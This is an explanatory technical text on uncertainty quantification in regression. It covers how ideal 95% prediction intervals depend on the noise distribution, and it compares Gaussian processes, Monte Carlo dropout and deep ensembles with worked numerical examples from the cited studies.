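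Coverage would hardly reveal the mistake, because ±1.96 contains 94.8% of the outcomes. The outcomes it misses are all above the upper bound, and the width between −1.96 and −1 is wasted because no outcomes fall there.

| Noise family (SD = 1) | Central 95% interval | Coverage of ±1.96 | Total bound error of the exact central interval if ±1.96 is taken as ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −1.960 to 1.960 | 95.0% | 0 |
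| Uniform | −1.645 to 1.645 | 100% | 0.63 |
| Laplace | −2.118 to 2.118 | 93.7% | 0.32 |
| Exponential, centred | −0.975 to 2.689 | 94.8% | 1.71 |

The exponential has by far the largest error in the table, although its coverage is the closest to 95% apart from the Gaussian's.

If no formula for the quantiles exists, the researcher can draw values of v, sort them and read off the 2.5% and 97.5% points. Tail quantiles take many draws to estimate accurately. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of each bound is about 0.03σ for Gaussian noise, but 0.06σ for the upper bound of exponential noise. A million draws would reduce these errors tenfold and take little time when the noise comes from a random-number generator.

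Skewed noise also needs to be centred. In Pearce and colleagues' exponential problem, the noise is 0.2ε and ε has mean x², so the true mean of y is 0.3 sin(x) + 0.2x². At x = 2 the true mean is 1.07 and the sine term is 0.27, so treating the sine term as f(x) would give a correct model an apparent error of 0.8. The central 95% interval at x = 2 runs from 0.29 to 3.22. A Gaussian interval with the correct mean and standard deviation runs from −0.50 to 2.64, which extends well below 0.27, the smallest possible value of y.

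Pearce and colleagues compared two networks on this problem and its Gaussian counterpart, using 200 training points between −2 and 2. One network predicted the mean and variance of a Gaussian. The other predicted the interval's two bounds directly, and its training loss rewarded narrow intervals that contained 95% of the data. The Gaussian network came very close to the ideal bounds when the noise was Gaussian but did badly when it was exponential, producing much wider intervals than the other network. The network that predicted bounds did reasonably well on both problems, except where data were sparse.

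### Central or shortest

For symmetric noise with a single peak, such as Gaussian or Laplace noise, the central interval is also the shortest. For skewed noise the two differ, and the researcher has to choose one as the ideal before seeing any results. In the exponential example, a model that returned the exact shortest interval would have a total error of 0.72 against the central one. A researcher who reported the better of the two scores for each model could be comparing the models against different targets.

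The choice between the central and shortest intervals should match the interval the methods are designed to produce. Quantile regression, which trains a model to predict chosen quantiles, is normally used to predict the 2.5% and 97.5% points, which bound the central interval. Pearce and colleagues' principle that intervals should be as narrow as possible implies using the shortest interval. Uniform noise has no unique shortest interval, since any interval spanning 95% of its range contains 95% of outcomes. The central interval always exists for continuous noise and is usually easier to compute.

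Pearce and colleagues' principle is to minimize the average width of the intervals subject to 95% coverage over the whole dataset. When the noise is heteroscedastic, the optimal intervals under this principle don't have 95% coverage at each input. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 at half of the inputs and 3 at the other half. Widening an interval slightly adds more coverage where outcomes are denser near its bounds, so the optimal intervals have the same density at their bounds everywhere. The half-widths are then 2.30 at the quieter inputs and 5.28 at the noisier ones, with coverage of 97.9% and 92.2%. The average half-width is 3.79, compared with 3.92 for the ideal intervals. A model that reached this optimum exactly would still have an average total bound error of 0.94.

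A model with exact estimates of f(x) and σ(x) could still return those intervals, so this error does not come from model ignorance. A fair test has to use methods that target 95% coverage for each input, or compute the intervals that each method would give using the exact f(x) and σ(x).

### Noise with two peaks

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues built a problem similar to the sine-or-cosine example in the first section,

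y = 0.5 ± cos(2πx) + ε

in which the plus and minus signs are equally likely and ε is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05. At x = 0 the outcomes cluster tightly around −0.5 and 1.5. The overall standard deviation is 1.00, so the Gaussian formula gives an interval from −1.46 to 2.46.

The central interval is shorter. It leaves out 2.5% of all outcomes at the bottom, which is 5% of the lower cluster, so it starts at −0.5 − 1.645 × 0.05 = −0.58. By symmetry it ends at 1.58. It contains 95% of outcomes, but most of its width is empty. Two separate intervals, from −0.60 to −0.40 and from 1.40 to 1.60, also contain 95% of outcomes. Their total width is 0.39, compared with 2.16 for the central interval.

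At x = 0.25 the cosine is zero, so the two clusters merge and a single interval from 0.40 to 0.60 is enough. The number of intervals needed therefore changes with x. A score that compares one lower bound and one upper bound cannot capture this, and Morales and Sheppard name noise with several peaks as a limit of their approach. A researcher can still compare central intervals as long as the conclusion concerns only the two outer bounds, because a model could get both bounds right and still miss the empty region between the clusters.

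### Simulating outcomes from a real dataset

Invented functions give the researcher full control, but they may not resemble real problems, as Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) point out in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* They therefore also built a simulation from Boston Housing, a standard dataset with 506 records of house prices in the suburbs of Boston and 13 input variables, such as crime rates and the average number of rooms. Their recipe uses random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees:

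1. Fit a random forest to the real prices and take its predictions as the true mean f(x).
2. Subtract the predictions from the real prices to obtain the residuals.
3. Fit a second forest to the squared residuals and take its predictions as the true noise variance σ²(x).
4. Keep the real inputs and draw new prices from a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x) and variance σ²(x).

Both forests had 100 trees with a maximum depth of three. Steps 1 and 3 determine the ideal interval at each house, and repeating step 4 produces as many datasets as the researcher wants. Sluijterman and colleagues used 100 datasets to check the coverage of intervals at individual houses.

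Keeping the real inputs preserves the relations between them, which would be hard to imitate. It also keeps the real dataset's sparse regions, so the researcher can choose where to put a gap only by withholding some of the houses.

Trees of depth three are crude, and any real structure they miss ends up in the residuals and is then simulated as noise, so the simulated noise should not be taken as an estimate of the noise in real house prices. The simulated f(x) also jumps at the thresholds where the trees split the data, whereas real prices may change smoothly. The ideal interval is still correct for the simulated prices, because the two forests generated them.

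Step 4 assumes Gaussian noise, and Sluijterman and colleagues suggest trying other distributions. One way is to divide each residual by its predicted standard deviation, rescale the results to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and draw v from them. Skewness in the real prices would then carry over to the simulation, and the ideal bounds would come from the quantiles of the 506 rescaled values. Only about 13 values lie beyond each bound, so the simulated tails would roughly match the real ones, but the bounds would still be exact for the simulated data.

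### Running a simulator repeatedly

Some scientific simulators are random themselves, so a researcher can estimate f(x) and σ(x) from repeated runs at each input instead of inventing them.

Yi and Bessa built a dataset this way because they had trouble finding harder problems with known heteroscedastic noise. It concerns composite materials that deform permanently under load. Each input is a sequence of 100 strains, which describe how the material is stretched and sheared, and each output is the corresponding sequence of stresses. Each strain and stress has three components. The simulator computes the stresses in a small block of material containing randomly placed particles, so the same strains produce different stresses in different blocks. Smaller blocks give noisier results. The dataset comes in two versions, one with 0.048 mm blocks and one with 0.030 mm blocks, each with 1,000 training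 sequences and 100 test sequences.

They used 50 random particle arrangements to calculate the true noise. By the formula for repeated measurements, 50 runs at one input give the noise standard deviation to within about 10%, and the mean has a standard error of σ/√50 = 0.14σ. The "ideal" interval is therefore an estimate too. If the noise is Gaussian, each of its bounds has a standard error of

σ√(1/50 + 1.96²/98) = 0.24σ

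and a model that returned the exact ideal interval would have an average total bound error of about 0.39σ. With 1,000 runs that would fall to 0.09σ. Researchers who compare intervals on such a dataset should report this floor, because differences between good models may be smaller than it.

With only 50 runs, the bounds also depend on the Gaussian assumption, because the empirical 2.5% point would lie between the two smallest outcomes and be too unstable to use as a target.

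The 100 stresses in a sequence come from the same block, so their noise is correlated. An interval computed separately at each step should contain 95% of the stresses at that step, but fewer than 95% of sequences will stay inside all 100 intervals.

People can sometimes replace the simulator. Yi and Bessa also used APPA-REAL, a dataset of face photographs in which about 38 people guessed the age of the person in each photo. The spread of the guesses gives the noise standard deviation for a photo to within about 12% if the guesses are roughly Gaussian. The true mean here is the average guess, which may differ from the person's real age, and the noise is the disagreement among the guessers.

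## Estimating both parts with Gaussian processes and Monte Carlo dropout

A model under test has only the training pairs to build its interval from, so it must estimate the true mean, the noise variance and its own epistemic variance. A Gaussian process calculates the epistemic variance exactly, given assumptions about the smoothness of the function and the noise in the outcomes. Monte Carlo dropout estimates it from an ordinary neural network by running the network many times with random units switched off. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) presented Monte Carlo dropout as an approximation to a form of Gaussian process, but later researchers have disputed how good the approximation is.

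### How a Gaussian process works

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function f as random. Before any data arrive, it assigns a Gaussian distribution to the value of f at every input and a covariance to the values at every pair of inputs. The covariance comes from a formula called the kernel, which the researcher chooses. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

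Here s² is the prior variance, meaning the variance of f(x) before any data, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the function can change. The values of f at two inputs one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At three length scales the correlation is 0.01, so an outcome at one input provides almost no information about f at the other.

In the standard version, as Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, describe it, each outcome is f(x) plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² at every input. Suppose that the prior mean is zero and the only data point is an outcome y at x = 0. The variance of y is s² + σ², and its covariance with f(x) is k(x, 0), because the noise is independent of f. The usual rule for updating one Gaussian variable on another then gives

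posterior mean = k(x, 0)y / (s² + σ²)

posterior variance = s² − k(x, 0)² / (s² + σ²)

The posterior variance is the epistemic variance. Adding σ² gives the total variance, which sets the width of the prediction interval around the posterior mean.

With n outcomes the formulas keep the same form, but matrices replace the single numbers:

posterior mean = **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y**

posterior variance = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

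K holds the kernel values for every pair of training inputs, **k** holds those between the new input and each training input, **y** lists the outcomes, and I is the identity matrix.

With a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the ideal half-width is 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 at every input.

| x | Covariance with f(0) | Epistemic variance, one observation at 0 | Half-width, 95% prediction interval | Epistemic variance, ten observations at 0 |
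|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.31 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.92 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 2.18 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.19 | 1.00 |

If the single outcome is 2, the posterior mean at x = 0 is 1.6, which lies between the outcome and the prior mean of zero. At x = 3 it is 0.02, because the prediction there depends almost entirely on the prior.

Ten observations at x = 0 have the same effect as one observation of their average, whose noise variance is 0.025. The epistemic variance there falls to 1 − 1/1.025 = 0.024, while the noise variance of the next outcome remains 0.25. The half-width at x = 0 falls to 1.03, close to the ideal. The extra observations help much less at x = 1, where even unlimited data at x = 0 would leave an epistemic variance of 0.63, because f(0) only partly determines f(1).

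The epistemic variance also rises inside a gap in the data. With one observation at x = −1 and one at x = 1, it is 0.20 at both inputs and 0.47 midway between them.

### What the Gaussian process variance depends on

The outcomes appear in the formula for the posterior mean but not in the formula for the variance. With fixed settings, the variance therefore depends on where the data lie and how many there are, but not on how well the model fits them. In the example, an outcome of 20, about 18 standard deviations from the prior mean, would leave the epistemic variance at x = 0 unchanged at 0.20. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives the equivalent formula for Bayesian linear regression, which has the same property.

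Researchers usually fit s², ℓ and σ² to the data by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the model's probability density for all the outcomes together. The outcomes then affect the epistemic variance through these three numbers. An outcome of 20 would lead to a much larger prior variance or noise variance. But the calculation usually treats the fitted values as exact, so the result leaves out uncertainty about them.

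A wrong kernel gives a wrong estimate of epistemic variance. Suppose that the true length scale is 1 but the researcher uses 3. With one observation at x = 0, the model's epistemic variance at x = 1 is 0.28, but the average squared error of its posterior mean there is 0.80, nearly three times as large.

The kernel also sets how smooth the function is assumed to be, which is what allows noise to be separated from a jagged function. In the earlier example of five wheat plots 1 kg of nitrogen apart, a length scale far below 1 kg makes the plots unrelated. The probability of the yields then depends only on the sum s² + σ², and fitting cannot divide that sum between the function and the noise. With a length scale far above 4 kg, f is nearly constant over the five plots, and the model attributes their differences to noise.

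Standard Gaussian process regression assumes constant noise, which causes errors on problems such as Depeweg and colleagues' 7 sin(x) example. The noise variance in that example averages about 3.6 over inputs from −5 to 5. A Gaussian process that used this average and had the mean exactly right would give intervals with a half-width of 3.74 everywhere, but the ideal half-width is 5.88 at x = 0 and 0.42 at x = 3. Skewed noise causes a different error, because the interval is always symmetric around the mean.

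Exact calculation with a Gaussian process also becomes slow on large datasets. The usual method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight. Neural networks scale much better, and they are closely related to Gaussian processes mathematically. Yuan and colleagues restate the known result that a network with independent random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide.

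### Dropout as repeated prediction

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, the program switches off each hidden unit at random with probability p, the dropout rate, so that the output cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. Normally all units are active again when the network makes predictions. Monte Carlo dropout leaves the random switching on:

1. Train the network with dropout.
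2. For a new input, run the network T times, with a fresh random set of units switched off in each pass.
3. Use the average of the T outputs as the predicted mean.
4. Use their variance as the epistemic variance.
5. Add an estimate of the noise variance to obtain the total variance.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots and considered ten enough for a reasonable estimate. By the formula for repeated measurements, a variance estimated from ten passes has a relative error of about 47% if the outputs are roughly Gaussian, compared with 4.5% for 1,000 passes. Extra passes estimate the spread of the network's outputs more precisely, but they don't correct that spread if it is too wide or too narrow.

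For the noise, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant variance 1/τ, which they link to the training settings:

1/τ = 2Nλ / ((1 − p)l²)

N is the number of training points, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and l is the length scale of the prior on the weights. Their own formula has p in place of 1 − p because they use p for the probability of keeping a unit.

With p = 0.1, l = 1, λ = 0.001 and 100 training points, the noise variance is 0.22. With 1,000 points and the same settings, it is 2.2, even if the outcomes are no noisier. The formula therefore gives the noise level implied by the penalty and does not measure the noise in the data. In their experiments, Gal and Ghahramani chose the τ that scored best on held-out data and set the penalty to match.

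Alternatively, the network can have a second output that predicts σ²(x), trained with the Gaussian loss from the section on separating noise from ignorance. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) used this kind of noise estimate. The law of total variance then combines the noise and model ignorance parts. This version allows the noise to vary with x, but the network can still confuse noise with a jagged function.

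Without a separate noise term, the spread of predictions across passes has to account for noise as well as model ignorance. Yuan and colleagues trained networks on 200 points from 0.3 sin(πx) + 0.2ε, where the standard deviation of ε grows with the distance from zero. Their intervals extended three standard deviations of the passes on each side of the mean, with no noise variance added, and they adjusted the dropout rate to trade width against coverage. Adding random noise to the weights gave narrower intervals and higher coverage than dropout. But the spread had to cover noise in both methods, so the result does not show which one measured ignorance better.

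### The Bayesian reading and its critics

Gal and Ghahramani's 2016 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning gave dropout a Bayesian interpretation, which is the main reason for reading the spread as ignorance. Their argument uses variational inference, which replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In their family, each weight matrix has fixed entries, but randomly chosen columns are set to zero. They showed that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximately minimizes the distance between a member of this family and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another.

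They also reported that dropout gave a higher average log-likelihood on test data than two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten standard regression datasets. On Boston Housing, for example, it scored −2.46, compared with −2.57 and −2.90. The log-likelihood is higher when the mean is accurate and the total variance is suitable, and they had tuned τ on held-out data, so a good score can come from a good noise level even if the division between noise and ignorance is wrong.

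Gal and Ghahramani examined the spread more directly in tests on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Beyond the end of the data, the spread kept growing in a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It stayed bounded in a network of tanh units, whose outputs level off. They thought the results differed because the two kinds of unit correspond to different kernels. A researcher who chooses the type of unit therefore also chooses a prior, often without intending to.

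*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) tested the Bayesian interpretation of dropout on a problem whose exact posterior is known. The true function was a weighted sum of ten fixed curves, and the outcomes had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Dropout switches the ten weights on and off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions. The true function was not among them, so dropout gave it a probability of zero. The divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for dropout's distribution and between 0.8 and 4.2 for five Gaussian approximations.

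A prediction interval can still be good when the exact truth has zero probability, as it does under any finite collection of networks, because 1,024 well-placed functions could have the right mean and variance at every input. The more serious criticism is that training sets only the ten weights, and dropout produces the other functions by setting some of those weights to zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues describe this as a change of model in which each weight acquires a random on-off switch, and the data never update the switch's probability.

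Nemani and colleagues add the practical objection that users of dropout cannot directly specify their own prior or noise distribution.

### Why more data need not shrink the spread

A linear model shows the consequence of leaving the switches alone. Let the output be the sum of terms wᵢxᵢ, each a weight times an input. Dropout multiplies each term by zᵢ/(1 − p), where zᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The division by 1 − p keeps the average output unchanged. Since zᵢ has variance p(1 − p), the multiplier has variance p/(1 − p), and because the switches are independent

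variance over passes = p/(1 − p) × Σ(wᵢxᵢ)²

With two terms, 3 and 4, the output is 7 and the sum of squares is 25. The variance is 2.8 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 25 at a rate of 0.5. The formula doesn't include the number of training points or the noise variance, so more data can change the spread only by changing the weights, which settle at fixed values as data accumulate.

Suppose the true relation is y = x plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the inputs have an average square of 1. With plenty of data and a dropout rate of 0.1, the trained weight settles at 0.9, because dropout penalizes large weights. At x = 1, the variance of the prediction across dropout passes is 0.111 × 0.81 = 0.09. The variance of an ordinary least-squares estimate there is about 1/n, which is 0.01 for 100 points and 0.0001 for 10,000. A variance of 0.09 would be right for about 11 points, or for 100 points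 if the noise standard deviation were 3.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out a similar case and checked it by experiment. They trained a model with 500 weights and no inputs to match 3,200 numbers with an average of 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, their formula predicts a variance of 0.050. The measured variance was 0.058 when the numbers had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when it was 10. The variance of a simple average of the numbers would rise a hundredfold, from 0.0003 to 0.03. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 increased the model's variance to 0.214 and 0.249 in the two cases, a much larger effect than that of the noisier data.

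In the same formula, the variance is proportional to the square of the average outcome. Recording a temperature of 10 °C as 283 K would multiply the variance by about 800 without changing the information in the data. Standardizing the outcomes avoids this problem. A constant term in the final layer can also change the result. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a deeper network with such a term on noisy outcomes that averaged 0.5 at every input. Training set the constant to 0.5 and reduced the other weights to zero, so the spread vanished.

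Osband and colleagues proved a related result for networks of any design. Copying every training point many times does not change the distribution of dropout's outputs. In a Gaussian process, the copies would count as new evidence and reduce the epistemic variance, as ten observations did at x = 0. The proof assumes that the penalty on the weights stays the same as data accumulate. Gal and Ghahramani's formula would lower the penalty in proportion to 1/N for a fixed noise variance. In the linear model, this makes the problem slightly worse because a weaker penalty allows larger weights and so a larger spread.

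Deep networks have more freedom to adjust their weights. In Gal and Ghahramani's tanh network, dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 produced almost the same spread by the end of training. But the spread in Verdoja and Kyrki's deeper networks depended on the rate, and Nemani and colleagues found that dropout's uncertainty estimates were unstable when the rate, the length of training or the size of the network changed. *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks* (Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo, 2021) tested dropout and the bootstrap in simulations, and found that dropout intervals had correct coverage only at particular rates. Those rates also gave the most accurate predictions, so tuning the rate for accuracy may help.

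### Why the spread can stay flat across a gap

Changing the dropout rate rescales the spread, but an estimate of ignorance should also be larger where data are missing. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that dropout cannot make the variance rise between two regions where it is low. The proof is for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs.

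The proof is short. Each hidden unit computes a linear function aᵢ(x) of the input and outputs max(0, aᵢ(x)). Dropout makes the output weights wᵢ random and independent, so the variance of the network's output is

Σ Var(wᵢ) × max(0, aᵢ(x))²

plus a constant. Each squared term is zero on one side of a threshold and a rising parabola on the other, which is a convex shape, and a sum of convex functions is convex. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. If the variance is 0.20 at both x = −1 and x = 1, it can be at most 0.20 at x = 0. The Gaussian process with one observation at each of those inputs had 0.47 there.

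Foong and colleagues also showed that exact Bayesian inference does not have this limitation. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of data and compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior, and with the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. The latter two gave almost indistinguishable results, with much larger variance between the clusters than near the data. Dropout's variance was as small between the clusters as within them.

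The theoretical limit disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that such a network can approximate any continuous mean together with any continuous variance, and they fitted one directly to a variance curve with a peak in the middle. However, normal training does not aim at a chosen variance curve, and deeper networks could still show similar failures in their experiments. Applying dropout to the inputs as well removes the guarantee at any depth, because the variance then cannot be small at both of two inputs with very different predicted means.

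### A test against Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, published a direct comparison in December of that year. Their true function was

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

with r₀, r₁ and r₂ drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The training data left a gap from x = −0.5 to 0.5. The sine term alone departs from a straight line across the gap by up to 0.39, nearly eight times the lower of the two noise standard deviations, so a good model should be less certain there.

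They trained each model on 15, 50 and 150 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and also showed results for 50 points with a standard deviation of 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The Gaussian process used a squared exponential kernel with fitted settings. The third model was a Bayesian neural network with weights sampled by a method related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

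With all three sample sizes, the intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. Increasing the noise to 0.2 widened them, which it had not done in the linear model, but they still did not widen in the gap.

Training the dropout network from different random starts changed its mean prediction but not the flat shape of its spread. The means differed most where data were scarce, so when Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions from several starts, the overall spread rose in the gap and looked more like that of the other two models. The match was closer still when they trained without dropout and used dropout only for prediction. The extra width came from disagreement between separately trained networks, which is what a deep ensemble measures, and obtaining it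 requires training several networks instead of one.

A test with two inputs gave the same pattern. The researchers left out the data from a circular region where the true function oscillated. The Gaussian process, trained on 500 points, had higher variance inside the circle than outside. The dropout network, trained on 10,000 points, had constant variance and large errors inside the circle.

Djupskås and colleagues limit their conclusion to dropout as they implemented it and call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. They kept the dropout rate and other settings fixed across the experiments and judged the intervals mainly by comparing plots, without measuring how far each was from the ideal one. They also object that dropout's variance did not resemble the noise, even when they supplied the noise level during training. That objection is weak, because the variance over passes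 represents only ignorance and needs a separate noise term. The flat spread across the gap is stronger evidence against dropout, because the noise was no greater there than elsewhere and only ignorance should have increased.

### Learning the dropout rate

Gal and colleagues had already identified the problem with a fixed dropout rate in 2017: a network can then reduce its epistemic variance only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. Their remedy, concrete dropout, replaces each on-off switch with a continuous value between 0 and 1, so that training can adjust each layer's rate along with the weights. One part of the training loss pushes the rates towards 0.5, while the part that measures fit pushes them lower. The first part's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the rates should fall as data accumulate.

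They tested this on y = 2x + 8 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, using between 10 and 10,000 training points. As the data increased, the epistemic standard deviation fell and the estimated noise standard deviation approached 1. The dropout rates fell from about 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4. By the linear formula, this change alone would reduce the epistemic standard deviation by only 18% to 50%. With the same increase in data, the uncertainty of a fitted straight line would fall about 32-fold, so a comparable reduction in the network would have to come mostly from the weights. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the experiment did not check how the method behaves in gaps in the training data.

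The best recent result for learned dropout rates comes from *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026). Chavare trained networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a collision, given the thickness of its two steel parts. The networks were trained on 85 simulated crashes and tested on the movement of one point on the beam at 101 moments in each of five other crashes. Bands of two standard deviations on each side of the dropout prediction contained the simulated movement every time, while bands from an ensemble of ten networks contained it 42.2% of the time. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate, with an average error of 2.89% compared with 4.50%, but its bands were little more than half as wide as the dropout bands.

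Full coverage shows that dropout's bands were wide enough on these five runs, but not that they were wider where model ignorance was greater. Their average width varied only from 12.6 to 15.3 mm between runs, and its correlation with the reported error was about 0.03, although five runs are too few to measure a correlation well. The run with the largest error did have the widest band. Within each run, the bands also widened late in the crash, where predictions from similar networks tend to drift.

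In a 2026 survey of the field, however, Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that dropout tends to underestimate ignorance far from the training data, because its random variations all stay close to a single trained network. They note that dropout remains a common baseline and a practical choice when computing power is limited.

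## Estimating both parts with ensembles

A deep ensemble estimates model ignorance from the disagreement between several networks trained separately from different random starts. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Each network also estimates the noise, so the ensemble estimates both parts of the total variance.

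### Training a network to output a mean and a variance

Each network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The variance must be positive, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compute it from the network's raw second output, z, as log(1 + e^z) plus a small constant such as 10⁻⁶. Training minimizes the Gaussian negative log-likelihood described earlier, which is half the sum of (y − μ(x))²/σ²(x) and log σ²(x), averaged over the data.

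The data contain no direct measurements of the variance, so the second output has to learn from the errors of the first. Suppose the predicted mean is off by 2. The loss is then 2.00 if the predicted variance is 1, 1.19 if it is 4 and 1.51 if it is 16. It is lowest at 4, the squared error. Over many outcomes near the same input, the variance that minimizes the loss is the average squared error, which equals the noise variance if μ(x) equals f(x).

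### Combining the members

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train every member on the whole dataset and vary only the initial weights and the order of the data. They use five members by default. They also tried training each member on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement, but this made performance worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

The ensemble's prediction is an equally weighted mixture of the members' Gaussians. To compute intervals, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. That variance is the average of the members' predicted noise variances plus the variance of their predicted means, by the law of total variance.

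Suppose three members predict means of 2.0, 2.4 and 1.9 and noise variances of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8.

- The ensemble mean is (2.0 + 2.4 + 1.9)/3 = 2.1.
- The noise variance is (1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8)/3 = 1.0.
- The epistemic variance is (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2²)/3 = 0.047.
- The total variance is 1.047, so the standard deviation is 1.023.
- The 95% interval is 2.1 ± 1.96 × 1.023, or 0.095 to 4.105.

The single Gaussian is a good approximation here, since the interval contains 94.9% of the mixture's probability.

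The formula divides the squared deviations by M, the number of members. Dividing by M − 1 instead gives the usual unbiased estimate of a variance from a small sample. With M − 1, the epistemic variance becomes 0.14/2 = 0.07 and the interval runs from 0.073 to 4.127, which is 1% wider. But the epistemic standard deviation rises by 22%, from 0.216 to 0.265, so the choice matters for anyone who reports model ignorance separately. With five members, the standard deviation would rise by 12%.

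### How ignorance ends up in the noise estimate

The variance output learns the average squared error of the mean output, whatever the cause of the error. Where the mean is wrong, the variance output tends towards

σ²(x) + [f(x) − μ(x)]²

and the second term is ignorance that the model counts as noise. If the noise standard deviation is 0.1 and the mean is off by 0.3, the estimated noise variance is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, ten times the true value.

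The inflated variance slows any later correction of the mean, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the mean output, (μ(x) − y)/σ²(x), shrinks as the predicted variance grows. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using y = 0.4 sin(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A flat line through a full wave has an average squared error of 0.08, 800 times the noise variance of 0.0001. Once the network fits one part of the curve, the predicted variance there falls towards the noise variance. An error in that part then produces a gradient up to 800 times as large as an equal error where the prediction is still flat.

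After ten million updates, their network still had not fitted part of the curve. Training on squared error alone fitted all of it in 100,000 updates.

Low weight is appropriate for points that really are noisy. But Seitzer and colleagues also trained networks to predict how an object would move in a simple simulation, and found that the loss led the networks to ignore some points with little noise. These were the most important points because they recorded physical interactions.

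### The β-weighted loss

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy multiplies the loss at each point by a power of the predicted variance:

σ^(2β)(x) × ½ [(y − μ(x))² / σ²(x) + log σ²(x)]

Training treats the multiplier as a constant when it computes derivatives, so the multiplier only changes how much each point counts. The derivative with respect to the mean becomes

(μ(x) − y) / σ^(2−2β)(x)

Setting β to 0 gives the original loss. Setting it to 1 removes the variance from the gradient for the mean, as in squared-error training. Seitzer and colleagues suggest starting with 0.5, which divides the error in that gradient by the standard deviation. In the sine example, this reduces the imbalance from 800 to about 28.

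On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the typical prediction error fell from 2.25 with the original loss to 1.12 with β = 0.5. But on a small dataset about yachts, the error rose from 1.22 to 2.35, although it varied widely between runs. Across 12 datasets, the accuracy of the original loss was statistically indistinguishable from the best method's on 5, compared with 7 for β = 0.5. Plain squared-error training was statistically indistinguishable from the best method on all 12, but it does not estimate the noise.

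### Training the mean and the variance in turn

Other researchers have put a prior on the variance or rewritten the Gaussian in terms of different parameters. Yi and Bessa separate the two tasks instead. Their cooperative variance method, first released in May 2025, has three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the mean, treating the noise as constant.
2. Hold the mean fixed and train a second network on the squared residuals, r = (y − μ(x))².
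3. Hold the noise variance fixed and train a Bayesian network or an ensemble, which gives a new mean and an epistemic variance.

Steps 2 and 3 can then be repeated with the new mean. One repetition was enough for convergence on every dataset Yi and Bessa tried.

If the noise is Gaussian and the mean is correct, r follows a Gamma distribution with shape ½ and mean σ²(x). The second network therefore outputs the shape α and rate λ of a Gamma distribution, and the noise variance is α/λ. The loss for this distribution avoids the high powers of the variance that make the Gaussian loss unstable.

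Yi and Bessa tested the method on their simulated composite materials, where repeated simulations give the noise level. They first compared losses for step 2, with the rest of the method unchanged. With 50 training sequences, the error of the mean was 15.1 with the Gamma loss and 24.7 with the β-weighted loss, and the distance between the estimated and true noise distributions was 0.021 and 0.043, respectively. With 1,000 sequences, the two losses differed less: the Gamma loss gave 4.8 for the mean and 0.0067 for the noise, and the β-weighted loss gave 5.8 and 0.0104.

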